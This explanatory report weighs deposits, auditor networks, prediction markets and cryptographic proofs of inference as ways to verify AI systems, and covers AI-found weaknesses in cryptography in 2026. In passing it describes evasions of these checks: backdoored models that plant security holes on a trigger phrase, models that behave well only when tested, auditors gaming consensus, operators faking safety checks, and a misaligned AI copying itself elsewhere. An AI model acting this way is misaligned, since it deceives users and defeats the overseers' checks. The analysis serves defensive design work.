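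AI researchers are familiar with this kind of failure, in which a system meets its specification but not its designers' intent. The rescue is harder to copy because it relied on the stolen ether sitting in an account that everyone could see, a rule that kept it there for weeks, and a majority being able to reverse the theft by editing a record. Similar delays could help with an AI agent that moves money, but not with an AI that had already copied itself to other computers or helped somebody make a pathogen.

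### When a deposit deters cheating

The DAO's attacker had no deposit to lose. Several designers want to extend staking and slashing to AI, so that whoever runs a model, or checks its work, has a stake to lose. Let *G* be what the cheater gains, *p* the chance of detection and *S* the stake. Cheating loses money on average if

*p* × *S* > *G*.

Suppose a hospital pays an operator to run a safety check on every answer its chatbot gives. Each check costs the operator $10 in computing, so skipping one and reporting a pass saves $10. If an auditor repeats 2% of the checks and always notices a skipped one, the stake the operator forfeits when caught has to be more than $10 ÷ 0.02, or $500, to make skipping unprofitable on average. With a stake of $1,000, each skipped check saves the operator $10 but loses it an average of $20. But if the auditor notices only half of the skipped checks it repeats,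 the chance of being caught falls to 1% and the operator breaks even.

Slow penalties weaken the deterrent further. If an auditor reports only once per hundred checks, an operator can skip all hundred and gain $1,000 before any penalty. If the auditor has an 87% chance of catching at least one skipped check, the operator's expected loss on a $1,000 stake is about $870, so cheating is profitable. The stake has to cover everything the operator could gain before the first penalty.

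A bigger stake would be a stronger deterrent, but honest operators would also lose more when auditors made mistakes. If an honest operator has a one in 10,000 chance per check of wrongly losing $1 million, the average loss is $100 a check, ten times the cost of the work. Few honest operators would take the job, and only rich ones could afford the stake.

The condition leaves out the victims' losses. An operator who saves $10 might let through advice that kills a patient. A suitable deposit still discourages greed, but it does little about carelessness, and less about someone who wants to cause harm and would gladly lose the deposit to do it. Kleros acknowledges that a blockchain can penalize people only up to the amount they have deposited, whereas courts can set fines more flexibly. Courts can't collect more than a defendant owns, but they can send people to prison. No realistic deposit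 would come close to covering the damage from an accident that kills thousands. And if a misaligned AI causes the accident, the deposit belongs to its operator, who may not have expected it either. The deposit deters the AI only if the AI cares about losing the operator's money.

Insurance could raise the sums available, and *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes making it compulsory. The proposal would enter AI agents in a global blockchain registry, sort them into four tiers of risk and send disputes to decentralized courts. It would also create legal entities with limited liability for AI agents, which would presumably cap what victims could recover beyond the insurance. It would ban agents in the top tier, such as those built for warfare or mass surveillance, with severe penalties. Enforcing the ban would require a government, since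 the people building such agents are unlikely to register them. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper includes no tests of it.

Deposits fail when no verifier can recognize the cheating, because *p* is then zero and no stake is large enough to deter it. Ethereum mostly avoids this problem by slashing only for offences that a computer can prove, such as signing two contradictory votes with the same key. Cryptographers can also prove that a machine ran a particular model, but a model that runs correctly may still deceive its users. When nobody can supply a proof, designers usually fall back on a vote.

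### Paying a network of auditors

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a detailed design in which an AI agent needs approval from a network of paid auditors before taking sensitive actions, such as deleting files, transferring money, emailing outsiders or running arbitrary code.

The agent first submits a request that gives its proposed action, the reason for it and its urgency. Auditors then judge whether the action fits the user's goal, whether its details are reasonable and whether it breaks any policy. If a majority approves, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent must make a new plan. A blockchain records the decision either way.

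The network has three kinds of auditor. Ordinary programs check calculations and formats for a cent or less, language models check routine reasoning for up to ten cents, and human experts take the hardest cases for $1 to $10. A lottery picks the auditors for each item, favoring those with larger stakes. To stop auditors from copying each other, the protocol requires each one to publish a hash of their vote combined with a random number. They reveal their votes only after everyone has published their hash, and anyone who fails to reveal forfeits their stake for that round.

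Auditors earn 6 units for voting with the consensus and risk losing 8 for voting against it. The probability of losing them depends on the auditor's past record and reaches 50% for the worst. Huang and colleagues assume that an honest human is wrong 30% of the time. Even with the worst record, such a person earns an average of 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 8 = 3 units per item, while a malicious auditor with the same record who always votes wrongly loses an average of 0.5 × 8 = 4.

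This arithmetic works only if the consensus is right, because an auditor is penalized for disagreeing with the others. Someone who alone notices that an action is dangerous is penalized like a saboteur. An auditor can expect to do better by voting honestly only if they think the others are more likely than not to agree. A patient attacker also does better than the calculation suggests. Three honest votes earn enough to cover the penalty for one dishonest vote, so an attacker can behave well until an important case comes up. Huang and colleagues expect the reputation scores and the random selection to discourage this, but a good reputation lowers the chance of a penalty.

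The consensus may often be wrong, at least among humans. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, one expert in ten is malicious and the rest err 30% of the time, so each votes correctly with a probability of 63%. The two-thirds rule for auditing reasoning requires at least four out of five to vote correctly, and the chance of that is only about 39%. (The paper gives a much higher figure, but 39% follows from its own formula.) For language models, Huang and colleagues assume a 5% error rate and no malice, so a design meant to check untrustworthy AI assumes that its AI auditors are trustworthy. It also treats auditors' errors as independent, although models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

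Huang and colleagues tested the approval system on WebArena and AgentBench, two sets of tasks in which agents use websites and other software.

| Measure | Agents alone | Agents needing approval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| Harmful actions | 8.2% | 0.4% |
| Recovery from failures | 12.1% | 73.4% |

Approval raised costs by 8.3% and added an average delay of 340 milliseconds. The large fall in harmful actions is good evidence for checking agents' actions before they happen. It provides little evidence about decentralization, because the comparison was with agents that nobody checked. One company running the same checks might have done just as well. The delay is surprisingly short, given that Huang and colleagues estimate 7.5 seconds for an audit by language models and at least a minute when humans take part. Most of the agents' actions probably needed no approval.

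To protect privacy, each auditor sees only a fragment of the work, and Huang and colleagues admit that errors spread over several fragments may escape notice. A harmful plan made up of innocent-looking steps could presumably get through in the same way. Their sample smart contract is supposed to require two approvals for a sensitive action, but it checks only that the request lists at least two addresses, not whether the owners of those addresses agreed. The contract is only an illustration and nobody's money depends on it, but it shows how easily code can differ from what was intended, as it did with The DAO.

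### Betting on policies

Prediction markets could draw on the knowledge of people outside any panel of auditors. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 8 cents means they collectively put the chance at about 8%. A market on whether a new AI model will cause a serious accident within a year would reward anyone who knew something the developer had left out of its safety report.

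Hanson went further in 2000 with futarchy, a system in which people vote on goals and market prices determine which policies to adopt. Suppose a country is considering compulsory outside testing of AI models. Its citizens agree on an index of national welfare. Traders then use two markets to bet on the index's value in five years, one conditional on the law passing and the other on it failing. If the forecasts are 62 with the law and 58 without it, the law passes. The exchange refunds bets in the market for the option not taken and settles the rest five years later.

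Buterin discussed futarchy in his 2016 essay because the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had proposed running a democracy this way, as a DAO. He thought the hard part was choosing the index. It would have to rise with progress and with what people want, fall as threats to human survival grew, and be so easy to measure that nobody disputed the measurement. Choosing such an index is close to specifying a goal for an AI, and a bad index would have results similar to those of a bad goal. He was interested in versions that give markets limited powers and leave the rest to a vote. Huang and colleagues list futarchy among the methods that might one day govern their own network.

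Prediction markets work worst for the dangers that worry AI safety researchers most. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so the price of such a contract means very little. Bets on rare disasters also tie up traders' money for years. If officials keep the final say over whether to release a model, traders may expect a release only if secret tests have gone well. The forecast for what happens after release will then look good even if release itself makes things worse. Someone who can cause an accident can also profit by betting on it first.

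Deposits, penalties and markets also need someone to decide what happened. Media scholar Nathan Schneider's *Cryptoeconomics as a Limitation on Governance* describes how traders on the market Omen bet $1.45 million on whether Joe Biden would win the 2020 American election. A crowdsourced service was supposed to report the result but failed to settle on one, so the question went to a Kleros jury, whose members had staked tokens and would be rewarded for picking the winning answer. They decided for Biden on 20 December, more than six weeks after the vote. Deciding whether an AI system deceived its users would be much harder.

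### Schneider's objection and the reply

Schneider sees the Biden case as an example of economics replacing politics, by which he means, roughly, public discussion of the common good. The Kleros jurors did not deliberate, and only self-interest united them. He drew on interviews with people from thirteen blockchain projects and admires much of what they have built, but he thinks governing by incentives alone leaves out too much.

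On power, he objects that blockchain projects cannot easily tell people apart, so they usually allot votes by tokens held, which gives the rich the most votes. Companies also give large shareholders more votes, but they operate under laws made by governments that answer to people without shares. On motives, he argues that duty, honour and self-sacrifice hold most institutions together and are hard to reproduce with rewards. He also objects that incentives don't account for harm to outsiders, as when Bitcoin's miners profit from using as much electricity as a country. That last objection matters a great deal for AI, because most of the people an AI system could hurt will never own a token in the network that approved it.

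Some projects have already brought politics back. At The Graph, which helps programs search blockchain data, holders of 99.72% of the tokens voted for a technical change in March 2021. A council representing different groups of users still delayed it because of concerns people raised after the poll. Schneider wants more of this, with markets operating under rules that people make democratically.

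Kleros, which has a commercial interest in the question, published a reply. It agrees that people have motives that economics doesn't capture, and reports experiments in which most jurors turned down bribes worth more than they could earn by voting honestly. But it argues that a blockchain system must still withstand purely selfish participants, because anyone who finds a profitable exploit can program a bot to use it. The participants that best fit economic theory's assumption of selfishness may therefore not be human. This is a strong argument in a debate about AI agents, though it shows only that incentives are necessary.

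Kleros also defends its juries on practical grounds. Losing parties can appeal to larger juries, which cost more to bribe, and jurors earn their reward for agreeing with the last jury to hear the case. If a cartel captured the whole court, users could copy the software and start again without the cartel. In his own reply to Schneider, Buterin pointed out that this last defence relies on people talking to each other and agreeing to leave, as Ethereum's users did after The DAO hack. He noted that ordinary courts resist bribery because it is a crime and judges cannot sell their posts. Kleros accepts this, but adds that good judges are expensive and that many small disputes never reach a judge.

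All three end up favouring a mixture. Kleros's own example is a dispute between a landlord and a tenant in Mexico. Their contract named an accredited arbitrator, who passed the question to a Kleros jury. A Mexican court then upheld the decision, which made it enforceable under ordinary law.

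## Proving what a model computed

A company that pays for answers from a large AI model may be getting them from a cheaper one, and it can't tell from the text alone. This kind of cheating is easier to guard against than deception by the model itself, because the provider's claim is exact. It claims that a model with particular weights (the numbers learned in training) produced this reply to this prompt. Verified computation is any method that lets an outsider check such a claim. A provider can attach a cryptographic proof, let others repeat the work and dispute the result, run the model on a chip that signs a statement of what it ran, or allow a statistical comparison with a trusted copy. These methods differ greatly in cost and in whom users still have to trust.

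### Zero-knowledge proofs

When Kang proposed at Zuzalu in 2023 that AI companies be audited with zero-knowledge proofs, such proofs were impractical for large language models. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that makes them practical for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 400-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) lists co-authors from StarkWare and Succinct, two companies that build proof systems for blockchains. According to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), Starknet, a network that runs on top of Ethereum, relies on the same family of proofs. Academic cryptographers invented zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s, but blockchain companies funded much of the work that made them fast. This is probably the clearest case of a technique reaching a leading AI company by way of cryptocurrency.

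The provider first commits to the model's weights by cutting them into pieces, hashing each piece, and then hashing the hashes in pairs until a single short fingerprint remains. Changing any weight would change the fingerprint, so a provider that has published it can't switch models unnoticed. If the model's weights are open, anyone can compute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one. A company with secret weights mixes random data into the hashes so that the fingerprint reveals nothing about the weights.

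Next, the provider translates the model into equations. A model's work is mostly multiplication and addition. If one artificial neuron has weights 2 and −1 and receives the inputs 3 and 4, its output *y* must satisfy *y* = 2 × 3 − 1 × 4, so *y* is 2. The provider records every such intermediate value. For functions that are harder to write as equations, such as exponentials, it shows that each input and its output appear together in a row of a public table. The record gets very long. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a rival system for open-weight models, counts about 600 billion recorded values and 700 billion table lookups for a single text of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words).

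Numbers in Solberg's system wrap round to zero after about 2.1 billion, which suits the processor. But wrapping makes some false equations hold, as 10 + 5 = 3 does on a twelve-hour clock, and a cheating provider could exploit them. Solberg therefore had to set limits on every quantity in the model and prove that none of them ever wraps.

Checking all these equations one by one would take at least as long as running the model, so proof systems use random tests. Suppose the provider claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives *C*, where each table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Redoing the multiplication the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers. The checker can instead pick a random column of numbers, *r*, and compare *A* × (*B* × *r*) with *C* × *r*. This takes about 50 million, and a wrong *C* will almost never pass. Solberg's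 system uses a similar but more elaborate test, which works backwards from the model's output to its input.

The provider must not be able to predict the random numbers, or it could choose errors that pass the check. It gets the numbers by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so it learns them only after it can no longer change those commitments. Hashing also lets the provider write the whole proof alone, for anyone to check later. Solberg puts the chance of a false claim passing at about 1 in 2^103. To make the proof zero-knowledge, the provider must also add random masks to the values it reveals. Sable doesn't do this yet, and about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal a model's weights, which is harmless only if the weights are already public.

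### What the proofs cost and cover

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the main figures for FlashProve. Solberg's figures are for Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | 32 billion |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
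| Speed on one graphics chip | 110 tokens a second | 44 tokens a second |
| Computing time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

FlashProve is fastest per request when it proves 24 requests together, which takes almost four minutes. A single request takes about one minute. The provider must first spend 39 minutes committing to the weights, after which it can prove about 16 million requests.

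Proving times have fallen very quickly. *DiFR* (2025) repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a model with 13 billion parameters would take 18 days. That estimate assumed a separate proof for each token, but a prover can wait until the reply is finished and process all its tokens together. In May 2026, *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues) still put the limit for this method at about one billion parameters. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

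Smaller models need less equipment. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured DeepProve, another system for language models, at 57.1 tokens a minute with a 270-million-parameter model on an ordinary processor. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer so that many machines can work on it at once.

Even so, few providers would accept a 72-fold increase in computing for every reply. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a June survey, described systems like DeepProve as early-stage infrastructure that cannot simply replace ordinary model serving, and that description is still fair. Spot checks are more realistic. At FlashProve's rates, proving one reply in a hundred would increase the provider's computing by 72%, and one in a thousand by about 7%. The provider would have to commit to each reply before learning which ones it had to prove. For high-stakes decisions, the cost of proving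 every reply may be acceptable. Solberg estimates it at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, or about $16 per million tokens.

According to Solberg, who is describing a competitor, a default FlashProve proof checks a single token, the one the model rated most likely to follow the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but applies a looser standard than requiring each to be the model's first choice. FlashProve doesn't check sampling, the random choice among likely tokens that chatbots use to vary their answers. It also can't distinguish a reply that somebody has cut short from a complete one. Sable's proofs cover every token, the sampling and where the reply stops. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), which appeared in the same month and is aimed at commercial services, includes a table for the random noise used in sampling, so the lack of sampling checks may be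 temporary.

Both systems also change the model. Language models normally use floating-point numbers, which the chip rounds after every operation, but the equations require exact whole numbers. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B gives the highest probability to the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3% higher. Test scores changed less. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The proof applies only to the converted model, so a provider that wants to prove how its replies were computed has to serve that version to its customers.

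Xia and colleagues say this method requires no trusted parties. This is true of the mathematics if the hash functions resist attack, including attacks that AI systems may discover. But users also depend on the program that checks the proofs. Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve, and because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team stated the main guarantees in the proof-checking language Lean. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree. A person has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they express the intended guarantees.

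Somebody also has to check which model the fingerprint belongs to. Otherwise, a provider that committed to the cheap model from the start could keep producing valid proofs for years. The *NanoZK* procedure has the checker compare the fingerprint with the "announced model identity", which is easy for an open-weight model. If the weights are secret, customers have to either rely on an outside evaluator who has tested the model behind that fingerprint or take the company's word.

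### Disputes over a single step

A provider can avoid most of this overhead by posting its answer with a deposit and giving others a fixed time to object. Blockchain developers call this approach optimistic because everyone accepts the answer unless somebody challenges it. A challenger runs the same model on the same prompt. If the two answers differ, a smart contract must determine which is correct. Running a large language model in the contract would be far too expensive, but the contract can run one small step of the computation.

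Both sides treat the computation as a list of numbered steps and hash its complete state after each one. Suppose there are eight steps, and the two sides agree on the starting point but not on the result. They first compare their hashes after step 4, which match, so the error must come later. The hashes after step 6 differ, but those after step 5 match, so the dispute is about step 6. The contract carries out that one step, starting from the state both sides accept, and whoever got it wrong loses their deposit. Each round halves the number of steps in dispute, so a computation of 2^30 steps, a little over a billion, needs only 30 rounds. The cryptographers Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum published such a scheme for cloud computing in 2011. Xia and colleagues report that a team led by the researcher KD Conway more recently applied the idea to a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's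 LLaMA, running on standard PCs without graphics chips.

Honest parties can also disagree because of rounding. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves 100,000,000, since the format has no room for the last digit. So 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0, but if the chip does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. Graphics chips add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests they are handling. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but one can change which of two equally likely tokens the model picks, and every later token may then change. The contract would trace the disagreement to a single rounded sum and take an honest party's deposit.

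Allowing for small differences would prevent this, but it would also make some cheating possible. A cleaner solution is to use the whole-number models that the provers built, since whole numbers add up to the same total in any order. These models are no longer slow to run. On a single request, Solberg's version generated tokens slightly faster than a standard 8-bit version of the same model, and with 32 requests at once it reached 79% of that version's speed. The main remaining drawback is the loss of accuracy.

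Users have to trust that at least one honest challenger is checking, has the weights and can object in time. Companies that keep their weights secret therefore can't use this method unless they share them with challengers. If nobody cheats, challengers never win a deposit and may stop checking, which would make cheating safe. The answer also isn't final until the time for objections has passed, which is a problem for an agent that has to act at once.

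### Chips that sign for their work

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that runs code privately and signs a statement of what it ran. The chip maker puts a secret key in each chip and certifies the matching public key. When the provider loads a model and its software into the protected area, the chip hashes them and signs a statement containing the hash. The customer checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker and that the hash matches the model and software they expected. The software can then sign each reply with a key that never leaves the protected area.

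Running a secret model in a protected area of a chip takes far less computing than any other way of verifying every reply. Intel's older protected areas had only about 90 MB of fast memory, which made neural networks run slowly. Xia and colleagues cite work that divided up the data more cleverly, cutting one image classifier's running time from 26 times normal to 1.09 times. Newer chips such as Nvidia's H100 extend the protection to the graphics processor, where language models run. Xia and colleagues found that this method is the most widely used in industry.

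The chip maker fills the same role as the certificate authorities that Szabo complained about. If it lies, loses its keys or makes a design mistake, the signed statements are worthless, and customers might not find out. Researchers have also shown physical attacks on these chips, and the provider that customers are trying to check usually has physical access to the machines.

Xia and colleagues count one trusted party for each method, the chip maker in this one and an honest checker in disputes, which makes the two look more alike than they are. Anyone with the weights and a computer can be the honest checker, whereas the chip maker is a single company that buyers can't replace once they have the chips. Xia and colleagues do worry that industry is settling on the weakest form of trust by default.

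### Comparison with a reference run

Repeating a computation can expose a cheating provider even when honest results don't match exactly. In a statistical check, the verifier runs a trusted copy of the model on the same prompt and reply and measures how much the provider's results differ. Rounding causes small differences, and a different model causes larger ones. If both sides use the same random seed for sampling, the verifier can compare tokens directly. Other methods compare the model's internal values. In TOPLOC, published in 2025, the provider supplies compact hashes of some of these values, and anyone with the model can check whether they are close to the values from their own run.

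Suppose rounding changes one token in a hundred, independently of the others, and the checker compares 300 tokens with a reference run. An honest provider's output will differ at about three of them. If a provider secretly serves a compressed model that departs from the original as often as Solberg's whole-number version does, its output will differ at about 41. A checker that flags 15 or more differences will wrongly flag an honest provider less than once in a million checks, and will almost never miss the compressed model.

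However, providers change their chips and software, so the checker has to allow for legitimate differences that it hasn't seen before, and a careful cheat can stay within that allowance. A provider could also use the cheap model for only one request in fifty. The checker needs the model's weights as well, so the method is most useful for open-weight models or for a company checking its own servers.

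Some newer methods have the provider commit to an entire run and then reveal randomly chosen parts. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested this on Llama-2-7B. The provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the run, and the checker took 12.44 milliseconds to verify the revealed parts. zkLLM, a full proof system from 2024, took 388.3 seconds to prove a run of the same model. The faster method assumes that different models produce visibly different internal values, which is plausible for unrelated models but less certain for a model and a lightly altered copy of it.

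*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) still uses cryptographic proofs, but only for a few parts of the computation. In a run of Llama-2-70B, the provider sealed 163 chunks of the computation and proved five, three of them picked at random. Sealing and proving took 1,259 seconds, and checking took 46.3 seconds. The model handled at most eight tokens. The paper's percentages imply that the whole-number run took about 13 hours on a single processor thread, so this is far from a usable service.

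A provider that used the wrong weights throughout would fail a check on any chunk. One that tampered with a single chunk, and avoided the two that are not chosen at random, would have a 3 in 161 chance of being caught, or just under 2%. Deterring it would therefore take a deposit of at least 54 times what it gained each time it cheated.

| Method | Main cost | What users still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
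| Zero-knowledge proof | 41 to 94 times the computing | The hash functions, the checking program and whoever ties the fingerprint to a model |
| Dispute by re-execution | A second run by each checker, and a wait | At least one honest checker with the weights, and arithmetic that gives everyone the same result |
| Trusted execution environment | Little extra computing | The chip maker, the chip's design and whoever has physical access to it |
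| Statistical check | A reference run, usually on a sample of replies | The checker, its copy of the model and its threshold for honest differences |

### Audits and training runs

None of these methods can establish that a model is safe, honest or well trained. A model could write good code until a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and then add a security hole. FlashProve would produce a valid proof for the sabotaged code, because the committed model wrote it. Xia and colleagues describe such backdoors as "completely unexplored" in work on AI agents and blockchains.

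Mainstream researchers want the proofs for a narrower purpose. A company could give an outside evaluator one model to test and serve its customers another, and at present neither the evaluator nor the customers could tell. If the replies to both carry proofs with the same fingerprint, the test results apply to the model that customers are using. Constantin lists this among FlashProve's uses, along with letting customers of routing services check that they got the model they paid for and letting regulators check that a provider runs only approved models. Anthropic also mentions checking compliance with "AI pacing requirements", meaning limits on how fast companies develop stronger AI, though that would require accounting for all of a company's chips. It calls the project "intermediate progress".

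A company could also let an auditor test a model without handing it over. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, set out a procedure in which the order of events matters most:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure and which scores are acceptable.
2. The company commits to its weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts, so the company can't train the model to do well on them.
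4. The company runs the model and proves that the committed weights produced the score it reports.

An auditor might measure how well the model predicts ordinary text, how much its performance differs between two groups of people, or how reliably it refuses dangerous requests. Predicting one particular document unusually well would suggest that the model had memorized it. The auditor learns nothing about the weights beyond the score. Liang and colleagues report that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and that checking takes less than half a second. They timed the main operations separately, so a complete audit would take longer.

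Such an audit removes the need to trust the company's account of its own test results, but it doesn't improve the test. A model that behaves well on the auditor's texts may behave badly on others, and one that can recognize a test may behave well only during tests. The public also has to trust the auditor to pick sensible texts and report the result honestly. Liang and colleagues assume the auditor will do both. For a secret model, then, the cryptography works best as an addition to the outside evaluators that mainstream AI safety already relies on.

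Proving how a company trained a model is much harder. Training repeats a cycle of running the model, working out how each weight contributed to its errors, and adjusting all the weights. A full proof has to cover every cycle. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a 2024 system that took about 15 minutes to prove one cycle for a small image classifier. At that rate, a run of 100,000 cycles would take almost three years to prove. Another system took around 100 hours to certify that training on a small set of images had protected the privacy of the data.

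Repeating only part of the training takes less computation. In proof of learning, which Lui and colleagues list as the method used by the computing network Gensyn, the trainer saves copies of the model during training, and a checker repeats some of the training between those copies. The checker needs the training data and suitable chips, and faces the same rounding differences that arise in disputes over replies.

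In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang and colleagues avoid these demands by proving only how the finished model scores, even though the paper's full title includes "proof of training". A company could therefore pass their audit with a model trained on stolen data or with more computing power than the law allowed.

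## What AI does to the cryptography and code underneath

The deposits, proofs and signed statements described so far depend on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve and on programs working as intended. In 2026 AI models found weaknesses in some of the mathematics. They have also become good at breaking smart contracts and at proving that a program is free of certain errors.

### The warning of 2 December 2026

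On 2 December three US agencies issued a joint statement about discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to them. The agencies were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as saying that the discoveries affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The agencies named no algorithm. They urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

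In a separate release that day, the NSA called the discoveries, combined with quantum computing, a "significant threat". This release was addressed to operators of classified systems, which explains its apparent conflict with the other message. Their adversaries already store intercepted messages, hoping to read them later, so an attack that becomes practical in ten years can still expose messages sent today.

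On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. They did not publish the methods or name the algorithms.

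Outsiders had to work from hints. Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). But Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). RSA is an older method that protects much of the web, while elliptic curves protect nearly all cryptocurrency.

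### What a blockchain stands to lose

A blockchain uses several kinds of cryptography, and they would not all fail together.

| Part of the system | What it depends on | What someone who broke it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet signatures on Bitcoin and Ethereum | An elliptic curve called secp256k1 | Spend other people's money |
| Votes by Ethereum's validators | A curve called BLS12-381 | Approve a false record |
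| Many older zero-knowledge proofs | A curve called BN254 | Prove false statements |
| Mining, links between blocks, newer proofs | Hash functions | Alter old records or forge proofs |
| Signed statements from protected chips | The chip maker's signatures, usually on elliptic curves | Pretend that a different program ran |

In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a secret number, and the public key is a fixed point on the curve added to itself that many times. A computer can calculate the public key from the private key in a fraction of a second. Recovering the private key from the public key takes about 2^128 steps by the best published method for Bitcoin's curve, far more than all the world's computers could manage. Many Bitcoin addresses also show only a hash of the public key until the owner first spends from them, which gives the coins some extra protection.

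Ethereum's validators are computers that post deposits and vote on blocks. The elliptic curve they sign with lets the network combine thousands of signatures and check them as one. Anyone who could forge these signatures could get an honest validator slashed by signing contradictory votes in its name. Halvorsen (2026) reported in *Buterin* that Buterin said in early December that this cryptography was no longer comfortably safe.

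Buterin was extending a warning about BN254. On 6 December the Ethereum Foundation said that today's computers could attack the cryptography behind some privacy applications, and urged users of one of them, Tornado Cash, to withdraw their money. The foundation considered the Ethereum blockchain itself and ordinary wallets safe (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Tornado Cash pools identical deposits and pays anyone who proves that one of them is theirs, without revealing which. A thief who could forge such proofs could empty the pool.

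Estimates of the BN254 curve's security had been falling for years without AI. Cryptographers originally expected an attack on it to take about 2^128 steps. In 2016 Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a faster attack on curves of this type, which lowered estimates to about 2^100 steps, or roughly 270 million times fewer. Developers kept using the curve partly because Ethereum has built-in support for it.

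Hash functions look safer than elliptic curves because they have much less mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit, and quantum computers would speed up attacks on them only modestly. FlashProve and Sable, the systems for proving what a language model computed, rely on hashes, so a break in elliptic-curve cryptography would not undermine them. Trusted execution environments are in a worse position because they depend on keys inside the chip, and the NSA warns that such hardware may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase.

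### Moving to post-quantum cryptography

The NSA advises organizations to list every place where they use cryptography, start with whatever is hardest to update, and make sure new equipment can support different algorithms later. Otto (2026) concludes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that being able to swap algorithms now matters more than faith in any single one. US agencies have until 2035 to finish moving to quantum-resistant encryption, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems by mid-2027.

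A company can order its staff to install the new software, but a blockchain's developers first have to agree on a new kind of signature and persuade the network to accept it. Every owner must then use their old key to move their money to an account with a new key. People who have lost their keys can't do this, and many others won't hear about the change in time.

The community can leave the remaining coins for the first thief able to break the old signatures, or it can freeze them after a deadline, which takes money from owners who did nothing wrong. No rule in the code settles this, so people will have to decide, as they did after The DAO hack, and some may refuse to accept the decision.

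The new signatures are also much larger. A Bitcoin or Ethereum signature today takes about 64 bytes. The smallest in NIST's main lattice-based standard takes 2,420 bytes, and the smallest in its 2024 hash-based standard takes 7,856. (Lattice cryptography relies on the difficulty of finding short routes through a grid with hundreds of dimensions.) Thousands of computers have to receive and check every signature, and a network that keeps its present data limits could handle far fewer payments.

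Even so, Buterin sided with the hash-based approach in October without ruling out lattices, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Backs Ethereum’s Hash-Based Quantum Security Plan*. The choice looked better six weeks later, when Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography. Independent cryptographers called the attack impractical, and it is unrelated to the weaknesses behind the December warning. But Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, which NIST's main standards use.

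Hash-based signatures can't simply be added together as validators' signatures are now. Ethereum's researchers plan to compress many of them into a single hash-based proof, so the network's basic security will depend on new and complicated software. *Buterin duda de la criptografía de validadores de Ethereum* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that the developers have sped up this work but set no date. Buterin doesn't expect AI to break existing algorithms completely. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems* reports that he thinks some will need longer keys, which would make them slower.

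### The quarrel over disclosure

Buterin asked researchers to publish what they had found, or at least to name the affected algorithms. The labs and agencies declined to do either.

There is a good case for withholding the methods. A developer can fix a faulty program by sending out a correction, but when an algorithm's mathematics is weak, everyone who uses it has to replace it, which takes years. Criminals could use a published attack during all that time. Even naming the algorithm would help somewhat, because a rival laboratory could point its own models at that one problem, knowing there was something to find. Anthropic and OpenAI noted that American labs are not the only ones doing such research. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

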